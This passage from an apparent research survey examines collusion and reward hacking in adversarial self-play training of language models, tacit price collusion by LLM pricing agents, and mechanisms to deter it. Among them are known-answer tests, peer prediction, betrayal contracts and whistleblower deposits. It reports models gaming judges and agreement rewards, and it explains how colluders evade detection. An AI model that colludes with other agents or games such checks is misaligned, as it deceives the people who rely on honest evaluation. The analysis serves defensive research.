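Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone, against a fixed defender. It relied on a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks and kept returning to disinformation campaigns whatever request it was given. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Competition therefore made the attacks more varied, but it was not enough on its own, since self-play without the private reasoning step produced the least varied attacks of all.

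A defender trained alone on a fixed set of attacks had almost perfect training scores. But on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, WildJailbreak requests still succeeded 51.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% after self-play.

### Separate models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against zero-sum scoring and against sharing weights between attacker and defender. A model that can write harmful attacks is a poor starting point for a safe defender, and training in one role can affect behavior in the other, so that the attacker starts refusing to attack. Their system, AdvGame, trains the attacker and defender as separate models.

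Their objection to zero-sum scoring is that it rewards gibberish. Suppose an attacker finds a phrase that makes the defender produce random characters. This is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, so the defender loses and a zero-sum attacker wins, although nobody has learned how to get harmful information out of the model. AdvGame instead gives the attacker a goal of its own:

| Original request | Attacker earns more for | Defender earns more for |
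|---|---|---|
| Harmful | An answer that complies | A safe answer on a nearby topic |
| Harmless | An answer that avoids the request | An answer that complies |

Gibberish does badly in every cell. A judge model compares candidates in pairs and picks the better one, and an attack that changes the meaning of the request automatically loses to one that doesn't.

AdvGame also gives up some protection against collusion by dropping zero-sum scoring. On a harmful request, a harmless text that only resembles compliance might satisfy both the attacker's comparison and the defender's. Paulus and colleagues do not report this happening, and their results suggest it was not a serious problem. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 69.6% to 8.5%, and that of PAIR attacks fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. The version built on Llama 3.1, another small open model, lost more helpfulness.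 It complied with only 69.9% of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 98.8%.

One variant tested by Paulus and colleagues comes closest to the invoice scheme, in which both sides got paid and the filter hardly improved. In this variant, the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two. Attacker and defender both appeared to do better during training than in the standard version. In tests afterward, however, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the standard version. On HarmBench, another standard test, the rates were 14.1% and 4.7%. The models had probably learned to exploit the judge's scores. The two versions used different judges during training, so their training scores are not strictly comparable, but a developer relying on those scores would have chosen the worse defender.

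Keeping the attacker at its initial skill level also weakened the defender. WildJailbreak attacks then succeeded 16.6% of the time, though the result on HarmBench hardly changed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained two separate models and found the same dependence on a strong opponent. If both models start untrained, the defender soon dominates, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 32% of the time on average without this step and 22% with it, although the three runs differed widely.

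Bullwinkel and colleagues' models found other shortcuts too. Some attackers answered the harmful request themselves instead of getting the defender to do it. The researchers also gave an answer to an English request zero reward if more than 30% of its letters were non-Latin, to stop defenders from confusing the judge by switching to another alphabet.

The attacks had also grown more alike. One of the two failed remedies kept the attacker's wording from becoming too predictable, but the attacker's dominant strategy did not change. This lack of variety may have hurt the defender. When paired with the stronger of two attackers, the defender held the success rate of HarmBench attacks to 4.7%, but "Do Anything Now" prompts, an older style of jailbreak, still worked 24% of the time.

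| System, with a Qwen2.5-7B defender | Weights | WildJailbreak attack success, before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Self-RedTeam | Shared | 86.4% to 48.9% | 43% |
| AdvGame | Separate | 69.6% to 8.5% | 88% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | Separate | 85.9% to 21.2% | 75% |

The starting figures differ for the same model because the groups used different judges, so the last column is a fairer comparison than the final rates. But that column doesn't show whether separate weights are better. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame took their training requests from the same collection as this test, while Bullwinkel and colleagues took their harmful requests from elsewhere. AdvGame changed the judge, the scoring and the training algorithm along with the weights.

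### Solvers that grade their own answers

Other systems have one role write problems and another solve them. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model for both and checks its answers by running code. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes that outside check so that the method would work for ordinary math questions. It starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger and a Solver, and trains them in turn.

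The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns

$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{|C|}{B}\right),$$

where |*C*| is the number of similar questions in a batch of *B*. A question on which five answers out of ten agree earns up to 1, before the deduction for similar questions. One with nine matching answers earns at most 0.2, and unanimity earns nothing. The Solver then trains on questions with three to seven matching answers and earns 1 whenever it gives the official answer.

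Neither reward depends on whether the official answer is correct. A question at the edge of the Solver's ability earns the maximum, but so does an ambiguous question with two equally plausible readings. The filter discards questions whose answers scatter widely, but it keeps those whose answers split evenly.

A simple model in *DARC* (2026) helps explain why rewards of this kind can't measure progress. Let the Solver have ability *φ* and a question have difficulty *τ*, with a success probability of

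$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\phi-\tau)}}.$$

If the question-writer earns most when the Solver has a one-half probability of answering correctly, its best choice is to match the questions' difficulty to the Solver's skill (*τ* = *φ*). But the probability depends only on the difference between the two, so every score stays the same if the Solver gets worse and the questions get easier by the same amount.

R-Zero improved its models at first. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the average score on math tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The 0.6-billion-parameter version peaked after the first round. Huang and colleagues also checked samples of the larger model's questions with an outside model, and found that the share of official answers that were correct fell from 71% in the first round to 42% in the fourth.

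Wrong answers can't fully explain the decline, since the smallest model's scores began to fall while about 71% of its official answers were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies a model's existing biases. A single model playing both roles did worse than separate models, peaking at 47.3 in the first round and falling to 43.9 by the fourth. Fewer of its official answers were correct throughout. The researchers think a model may be overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

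R-Zero's penalty for similar questions compares only their wording, and only within one batch. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a question-writer under this kind of rule can still cycle through the same types of question from one round to the next, much as the generator that moved from 3s to 7s could later move back. It can also change the wording while testing the same skill.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, show how far a model's answers can be from the truth while still agreeing with each other. A proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and a solver predicts the output. One model plays both roles. In some runs the solver earned rewards for correct predictions, and in others for agreeing with its 15 other attempts. Some runs also used a filter that admitted only programs that ran properly and gave the same output twice.

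| Training setup | Final accuracy (14% before training) |
|---|---:|
| Filter on, reward for correct answers | 71% |
| Filter on, reward for agreement | 67% |
| Filter off, reward for correct answers | 0.2–0.6% |
| Filter off, reward for agreement | 0.2–0.7% |

Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement reached almost perfect scores within about 200 steps while getting almost everything wrong, because its attempts all gave the same wrong answer. Basing the proposer's reward on correct outputs did not prevent the collapse and even made it happen sooner. Pu and colleagues think this is because such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily.

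Solvers rewarded for correct answers failed instead because proposers had started writing programs whose output changed from run to run, so there was no stable answer to learn. In a simpler programming language where output could not change between runs, these solvers stayed at about their starting level.

The filter prevented collapse, but progress still stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs qualified as new training tasks, and the solver stopped improving once it had practiced enough on the old ones.

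Even perfect checking does not guarantee useful tasks. Bailey and colleagues trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each proof. When the problem-writer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, more than 80% of its problems became long statements whose parts were joined by "or". These problems were valid and hard enough to earn a reward, but they didn't help the solver learn to prove the intended theorems.

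Their remedy was to add a third model, the Guide. For a problem with solve rate *s*, the problem-writer earns

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

The first factor is 1 − *s*, but it is set to zero if the problem went unsolved or was among the easiest 30%. The second is the Guide's rating of how clear the problem is and how closely it relates to an unsolved theorem. With the Guide, the system's projected limit was 7% higher than ordinary reinforcement learning's. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the roughly 3,300 training problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per problem.

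The Guide's weights stay fixed during self-play, so it can't drift with the other two models. But all three began as copies of the same model, and the Guide's standards came from people. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions accordingly.

### AI agents that raise prices together

Payers may soon buy attacks and defenses from AI agents that somebody else has trained. Pricing experiments suggest that such agents can start to collude without further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in simulated markets with few sellers. The models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Concern about starting a price war was part of the reason. Harmless-looking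 changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how far prices rose, and the results carried over to auctions.

Language models can also collude by dividing markets among themselves, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when deciding how much of several goods to produce. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Calvano and colleagues had already shown by 2020 that much simpler programs, which learn by trial and error, could settle on high prices in repeated competition.

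These experiments involved sellers, who all gain when customers pay more. An attacker and a defender are in a similar position if a payer funds both, as in the invoice example, but not under zero-sum scoring. None of these studies tested attackers and defenders, so the evidence for attack markets is indirect. Still, the evidence weakens an assumption behind many safeguards that colluders must first find each other and agree on terms. Two agents that each learn to go easy on the other don't need to exchange messages or divide money.

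### Nothing to trace

HackerOne caught its employee by following access logs and payments. A self-play run leaves no such trail. No money changes hands, and common ownership proves nothing because one company usually owns both models. Two pricing agents may have owners who have never heard of each other. In both cases, the records would show every participant following the rules and earning what they allow.

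An investigator therefore has to judge the attacks and defenses themselves, and the choice of measurement matters. In another experiment, Pu and colleagues let a fixed share of bad programs past their filter. At 5%, accuracy on separate test questions fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but on the training tasks the gap between the solver's agreement score and its true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, accuracy on new questions of the kind the solver had trained on fell to 0.4%. An average that also included other kinds of question was still 32.9%, slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have concluded that training was working.

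## Ways to detect or deter collusion, and where each fails

In the invoice example, the payer inspected both submissions and still lost $1,500, because the attack worked and the patch blocked it. To do better, a payer can test the certifier, compare certifiers' reports, reward colluders who betray each other, look for links between accounts, or try the attack and the patch on outsiders.

### Known-answer tests

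A payer who doubts a certifier can slip in tasks whose results it already knows, such as a patch it knows to be useless. Suppose a fraction *p* of the certifier's tasks are tests, cheating earns the certifier *g* on each of the others, and failing a test costs *L*. Cheating on everything loses money when

$$L>\frac{g(1-p)}{p}.$$

With *g* = 100 and *p* = 0.02, the penalty must exceed 4,900. Few certifiers would have that much unpaid income at stake, so the payer will probably have to require a deposit. Raising *p* to 0.10 lowers that threshold to 900, but then a tenth of the certifier's time goes to work the payer doesn't need. Large penalties also hurt honest certifiers who make mistakes. At a penalty of 4,900, one who fails 5% of the tests loses an average of 4.90 per task and will want higher pay.

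These figures assume that cheaters can't recognize the tests. If they recognize a fraction *r* of them, the required penalty rises to

$$L>\frac{g(1-p)}{p(1-r)},$$

which is 49,000 at *r* = 0.9. If they recognize every test, no penalty is large enough.

Crowdsourcing platforms, which divide large jobs among many online workers, call these tests gold questions. They are common on Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that workers can identify gold questions by pooling what they have seen, because a platform has a limited number of them. The researchers built a browser plug-in and a shared server to do this.

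Suppose 1,000 workers do 100 tasks each, including two tests from a pool of 50, and each ordinary task goes to three workers. If 100 of the workers compare the tasks they received, each test will have reached four of them on average. Any task that at least four of them have seen must be a test, so they can identify about 57% of the pool with certainty. To deter cheaters who recognize that many tests, the penalty has to rise from 4,900 to about 11,400.

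Checco and colleagues report that the attack also worked when the platform randomized its tests or generated them automatically. A related paper, *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, found the most common countermeasures ineffective in practice. However, workers who used the plug-in spent more time on the questions it flagged without neglecting the rest, and the overall quality of their work improved. Being able to recognize a test therefore doesn't necessarily lead to cheating, although certifiers who could earn a bribe might behave differently from these workers.

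A known-answer test may miss a bribed certifier even if nobody can recognize it as a test. A careful bribed certifier approves bad work from only one partner and judges everyone else's honestly, so it fails only tests that seem to come from that partner. The payer can hide the submitters' names, but the partner can then mark its work so that the certifier recognizes it, much as a BitMind generator could mark its images. Known-answer tests also don't detect staging, because a certifier who says that the fake invoice got past the filter is telling the truth.

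### Peer prediction

Known-answer tests require someone to establish the right answers. Peer prediction avoids this by paying raters (here, the certifiers) based on how their reports compare with one another.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of customers who rate a plumber. A report earns money only if it matches another customer's, with $1.54 for a matching "good" and $2.62 for a matching "bad". If the other customer is honest, a satisfied customer expects to earn $1.34 for telling the truth and $0.34 for lying. Honest customers average about $1.40, but two who agree always to say "bad" get $2.62 every time, however good the plumber is.

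Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, analyze a payment that removes the reward for always giving the same answer. It builds on a 2013 design by Dasgupta and Ghosh. Two raters judge several tasks, at least one of which they share. For a shared task *k*, each receives

$$\mathbf{1}[r_1^k=r_2^k]-\mathbf{1}[r_1^\ell=r_2^{\ell'}],$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't. Tasks *ℓ* and *ℓ*′ are different, and each rater has judged one of them. The second term subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway.

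Suppose raters judge whether patches work, half of the patches work, and an honest rater is right 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree on the same patch when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Their ratings of two different patches match half the time.

| Raters' strategy | Agreement on a shared task | Agreement on different tasks | Average payment |
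|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "works" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Follow a secret rule | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Know which tasks the payer will compare | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The secret rule might be to say "works" whenever the patch has an even number of characters. The raters then agree on every shared patch, and their answers on the others look as varied as those of honest raters. They earn almost three times as much as honest raters without testing anything. The last row shows why raters must not know which tasks they share. If they know, they can agree on those tasks and deliberately disagree on the rest.

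Shnayder and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the labels relate, honesty pays raters at least as well as any other strategy based only on their judgments. The proof doesn't cover a secret rule based on other information. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that this problem is unavoidable when the payer has no correct answers and doesn't know in advance how honest reports are distributed. Such a payer cannot distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about an irrelevant feature that is easy to observe.

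The problem might be less serious if people rarely thought of secret rules, but Gao and colleagues describe mixed evidence. Participants reported honestly in several experiments, while in one they colluded on reports that carried no information.

Gao and colleagues recommend having a trusted expert recheck some of the work, paying raters for agreeing with the expert, and paying a flat amount for the rest. In the example above, suppose the expert is always right, each match pays 1, and honest judging costs a rater 0.03 in effort. Honest raters match the expert 80% of the time and secret-rule raters 50%, so honest judging pays better if the expert rechecks more than 10% of the patches. If the payer instead uses the multi-task payment for the unchecked patches, secret-rule raters are paid 0.32 more than honest ones for each of those patches, and the expert has to recheck more than 56% of all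 patches for honest judging to pay better.

Gao and colleagues prove that the simpler method needs fewer expert checks than any of the peer-prediction schemes they could compare it with, even though those schemes use more information. An earlier version of the simpler method worked well over three years of student grading in a large class. The method can also deter collusion among several accounts with one owner, because each account's pay depends on the expert and not on the other accounts.

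Experts can be expensive, however. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) helps compare the costs by rating a peer-prediction scheme from 0, equivalent to paying at random, to 1, equivalent to having experts check every task. A scheme with a high score can save a lot of money if one expert costs more than several ordinary raters.

Raters can also collude when labels have an order, such as the severity of a security flaw. If one rater sees a flaw as "low", another is fairly likely to see it as "medium", so the two can raise their pay by reporting "low" for both grades. The basic payment prevents this only if one rater seeing a label makes the other less likely to see any different label. In 325,523 assessments from online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that this condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their improved version also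 counts two different grades as agreement if honest raters tend to give them together. Raters then gain nothing by merging grades, but they can still collude by agreeing on a secret rule for choosing labels.

### Coalitions of everyone, and single owners

Jurca and Faltings explain that no payment rule can stop collusion when all raters take part and can pay one another. The coalition submits whichever reports earn the most money and compensates any member who would otherwise leave. One person who owns every account can do the same without paying anyone.

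In theory, a payer can deter one owner of many accounts from lying if at least one honest outsider also reports. The payer rewards the owner's accounts according to how well their combined reports predict the outsider's. Since the owner has seen the product through all those accounts, they predict best by reporting what they saw. But in Jurca and Faltings' simulations, the cost of these payments grew exponentially once one owner controlled more than half of the reports. When the reporters were separate people who could not pay each other, deterring collusion added almost nothing to the cost until about a third of them colluded.

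These designs need estimates of how often good and bad work occur, which are hard to make when the payer is looking for unknown attacks. They also assume that raters care only about what they earn for their reports. In the invoice example, colluders could offer a dishonest certifier up to $1,150. Honest reporting would have to pay at least that much more than lying on every report that somebody might want to buy.

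Zhao and colleagues combine peer prediction with known-answer tests. If nearly every submission is valid, raters can agree almost all the time by approving everything. Planted "flags" add variety, so a rater has to check submissions to match the others. As long as the other raters are honest, a rater who never checks cannot expect to profit. The scheme also tolerates some colluding raters, and it tolerates more when the gap between the payments for honest and dishonest reports is large relative to the overall size of the payments. However, anyone who knows where the flags are can still sell that information.

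### Contracts that reward betrayal

*Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a design meant to make colluders distrust each other. A client pays two cloud companies to do the same computation and compares their answers. The companies could collude by agreeing on a wrong answer instead of doing the work.

Under the prisoner's contract, each company posts a deposit. If their answers match, both companies get their fee and their deposit back. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation. A company that gave a wrong answer loses its deposit. That deposit pays the third party's fee, and the rest goes to the other company if it was honest.

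Suppose the client pays each company 100, the work costs 60, the third party charges 250 and the deposit is 320. The deposit has to exceed the cost of the work plus the third party's fee, which is 310 here. Honest companies earn 40 each, while colluders earn 100 each because they skip the work. But a company that betrays its partner by computing the right answer earns 100 − 60 + 320 − 250 = 110, which is more than it would earn by colluding, so neither can trust the other.

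The companies can restore trust in each other with a colluder's contract. The leader, which proposed the scheme, pays the follower a bribe of 20. Each company also locks up a deposit of 420, which it loses if it breaks the agreement. Betrayal would now leave the follower with 110 − 420 = −310, so both companies give the wrong answer they agreed on.

The client replies with a traitor's contract, which protects the first company to report the scheme. The follower submits the agreed wrong answer in public and secretly sends the client the right one. Because it appears to have colluded, it keeps the bribe and its side deposit. The client also repays what the follower loses under the prisoner's contract and adds a reward. The follower ends up with 130 instead of 120 and the leader loses 340, so a leader who expects this does not propose the scheme.

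| What the companies do | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both compute honestly | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Both give the wrong answer under the colluder's contract | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Follower openly breaks the colluder's contract | 100 | −310 | −210 |
| Follower keeps to it but secretly reports | −340 | 130 | −210 |

Someone who owns both companies cares only about the combined total in the last column. Collusion earns 200, honesty earns 80, and reporting leads to a loss of 210 in either case. The bribe and the traitor's reward only affect how the companies split the total, so they don't matter to this owner. Dong and colleagues explicitly treat each company as a separate party acting in its own interest.

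The design may also fail against separate companies, because they could write another contract to counter the traitor's contract. Dong and colleagues argue that colluders would gain nothing by this, because once the third party steps in, a company's pay depends only on whether it cheated. But when the answers match, the third party normally has no reason to step in, so if it does, the colluders can tell that somebody reported. A side contract could destroy both side deposits whenever this happens. The reporting follower would then have 130 − 420 = −290, and collusion would seem stable again. The client could hide the real reports by calling in the third party at random, but each false alarm would cost it 250.

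Dong and colleagues put the contracts on Ethereum, where the transactions for each cost less than a dollar. Their evidence that the contracts stop collusion is a mathematical proof, which assumes that no outsider pays the companies to cheat. The proof also requires a computation that gives the same answer every time, so that the third party can settle any dispute. Disputes over whether an attack reveals a real weakness are often harder to settle.

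### Whistleblower rewards for AI agents

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of AI agents, including robots. Each agent posts an honesty deposit, and the first colluder to report the others receives their deposits. The reporter must also post a second deposit, which it loses if the accused don't act as it predicted. Reports that come after the damage has begun earn nothing. A ring signature proves that the report came from a member of the group without revealing which one.

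In simulations with ten agents and tasks that paid 100 each, every language model colluded when there was no deposit. On the models' least random setting, Gemini agents stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek agents at 2,000. On the most random setting, it took a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring collusion close to zero for every model.

Anonymous reporting and rewards both affected how often agents colluded. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek agents colluded 63% of the time with anonymous reporting and 85% without it. Without the reward, DeepSeek's collusion rate fell at first but rose back to 53% at a deposit of 4,000.

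The results are encouraging but much weaker than the scheme's mathematical guarantee. With 1,000 tasks that pay 100 each and cost nothing to do, the proof requires a deposit of 50,000. The agents stopped colluding at much smaller deposits, which shows that they responded to the rules they were given, but different agents might not.

Ring signatures also protect a reporter's identity least when one attacker colludes with one defender, which is the case that matters most here. Liu and colleagues calculate that an observer has a one-in-ten chance of guessing which of ten agents reported. But if only an attacker and a defender knew about the scheme, the one who didn't report it knows at once that the other did.

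The whistleblower scheme assumes that agents have verified identities and act independently. If one owner controls all the colluding accounts and expects to be caught, one account can report the others early and recover the deposits they forfeit. Burning part of those deposits would make this costly, and Arbitrum pays defenders only a small share of a lost bond for the same reason. Whistleblower rewards would also do nothing about agents that have learned to go easy on each other without an agreement, because there would be no agreement to report.

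### Behavioral and ownership signals

If neither colluder will talk, a payer can look for signs that two accounts are linked. These include a defender who keeps answering the same attacker, a patch that arrives suspiciously fast, two accounts first funded by the same source, and a submission that copies an earlier one.

Repeated pairings of the same attacker and defender can indicate collusion, but some occur by chance. Suppose there are 50 attackers and 50 defenders, and each defender answers 20 attacks from randomly chosen attackers. A given pair meets 0.4 times on average, but with 2,500 possible pairs, one or two honest pairs will probably meet at least four times. A real market would have many more such pairs because people specialize.

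If the payer assigns defenders at random, the pattern is easier to interpret and colluders earn less. In the invoice example, the owner controls one of 50 defender accounts, so the attack has a 2% chance of reaching it, and the expected patch payment falls from $500 to $10. The detection rate needed to make staging unprofitable then falls from 33% to 22%. But the owner can still collect $1,000 for the attack.

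Colluders can avoid the other signs fairly easily. Someone who owns both accounts can wait a day before submitting a matching patch, and an honest defender with a good AI tool may produce one within minutes. Funding records are harder to fake, and payment records helped HackerOne identify its employee. On a public blockchain, anyone can see transfers between accounts. But strangers who buy tokens on the same exchange also share a funding source, and a careful owner can use a different exchange for each account.

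Duplicate checks work best against lazy copying. *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, by Seth Schilbe, describes their use on a Bittensor project that pays miners for AI shopping agents. The project compares file fingerprints to catch resubmitted agents and scans code for hidden answers. Some miners had already disguised their answers with simple ciphers, and Schilbe concedes that determined cheaters adapt faster than such checks can.

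Another method is to group accounts by how similar their answers are. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a system that does this and then uses gold questions to find groups run by one owner. It warns that owners may recognize those questions and disguise their accounts. The method also fits attacker-defender pairs poorly, because one account submits attacks and the other submits patches, so they may have no answers in common to compare.

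A payer could also ask people to judge suspicious accounts, as *Social Turing Tests* (2012) proposed for fake profiles on social networks. The paper notes that majority voting, the usual way to combine such judgments, is vulnerable to collusion among the judges.

If collusion is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest pairs than colluding ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacker-defender pairs collude, and a detector flags 90% of the colluding pairs and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 colluding pairs and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its accusations are correct.

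| Rule for accusing a pair | Colluding pairs accused | Honest pairs accused | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One signal | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Two signals with independent errors | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Two signals, half of the honest pairs flagged by one also flagged by the other | 81 | 248 | 25% |

These made-up figures show why a second signal helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Fast patches add little to repeated pairings, since an honest specialist produces both. A shared bank account would add much more. At 15% or 25%, a payer should use the signal to decide whom to investigate, not whom to fine.

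### Testing attacks and patches on outsiders

Other tests don't depend on who the participants are. The payer can try the attack on uninvolved defenders and the patch on attacks its author has never seen.

Suppose the company in the invoice example has ten other fraud filters and 100 secret fake invoices. It replaces the fixed payments with $1,000 times the share of the other filters that the attack defeats and $500 times the share of secret invoices that the patch blocks. The odd character gets past one filter, and the rule against it blocks four invoices. The owner of both accounts earns $100 + $20 = $120, or $70 after the $50 cost of staging. Honest work would have earned $300, so staging is less profitable even if nobody detects it.

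The owner could earn more with an attack that works widely and a patch that stops many other attacks, but that would be the work the company wanted. The company also has to run the patch on genuine invoices, because a patch that rejects every invoice would block all 100 fakes.

For hidden marks, BitMind could vary this test by recalculating each detector's score with one account's images left out at a time. This would take little extra computing because BitMind already needs every detector's answers to calculate the scores. If one detector loses its lead without a particular account's images, the pair deserves a closer look. An owner could avoid detection by spreading the mark across several generator accounts, so BitMind might also have to leave out groups of accounts.

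Outside tests also catch unintended failures, because they don't require evidence of a motive or an agreement. A GAN's generator that produces only 3s may fool its own discriminator, but it would do badly against one from another training run that had learned to reject 3s. A CycleGAN network that hides details in a map could be paired with a converter from another run, which probably couldn't decode them. When Paulus and colleagues changed how their judge scored answers, both sides appeared to improve in training, and only outside attacks revealed that the defender was weaker.

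Schilbe's shopping contest began testing agents on unseen tasks after agents with prepared answers dominated its rankings within weeks of launch, scoring over 90%. The contest now uses its public problems only as a qualifying round. Agents that pass face problems no competitor has seen, and the best one wins the emissions. A separate language model also reviews each agent's reasoning and lowers the scores of agents that show little reasoning.

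In the first three races, agents that did well in qualifying also did well on the hidden problems, and the organizers removed some that relied on prepared answers. Schilbe doesn't give enough figures to show how many cheaters got through. The code is public, and hidden problems become known once used, so each daily race needs new ones. A validator who sees the problems early could also sell them to a miner.

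Scores on small tests vary a lot by chance. Schilbe gives an example with 30 hidden problems and another in which the winning score rises from 55% to 60%. With 30 problems, a score of 55% has a standard error of about nine points, so that increase could be due to chance. Cutting the error to two points would take about 620 problems.

Secret attacks can also be expensive. If the company buys 100 good ones at $1,000 each and uses them to test 500 patches, they add $200 to the $500 cost of each patch. Submitters also learn something about the set from each result, so an owner with many accounts could submit slightly different patches until the score rises. Reporting only a pass or a fail slows this down, and regularly replacing some of the attacks limits the damage.

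The outside opponents have to be independent. If all ten filters use the same AI model, they may share a blind spot, and an attack on it would appear to work everywhere. If the colluders own some of the filters, they can let their own attacks through. The test can also undervalue honest work. An attack that exploits a mistake in one company's filter may fail on every other filter and still be something that company needs to know about. In such cases, the company could ask an independent expert whether a real fraudster would find the attack useful.

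A planted bug can pass all of these tests. If a developer deliberately leaves out a length check and a friend reports the bug, the attack exploits a real flaw, and the patch can block every other attack on that flaw.
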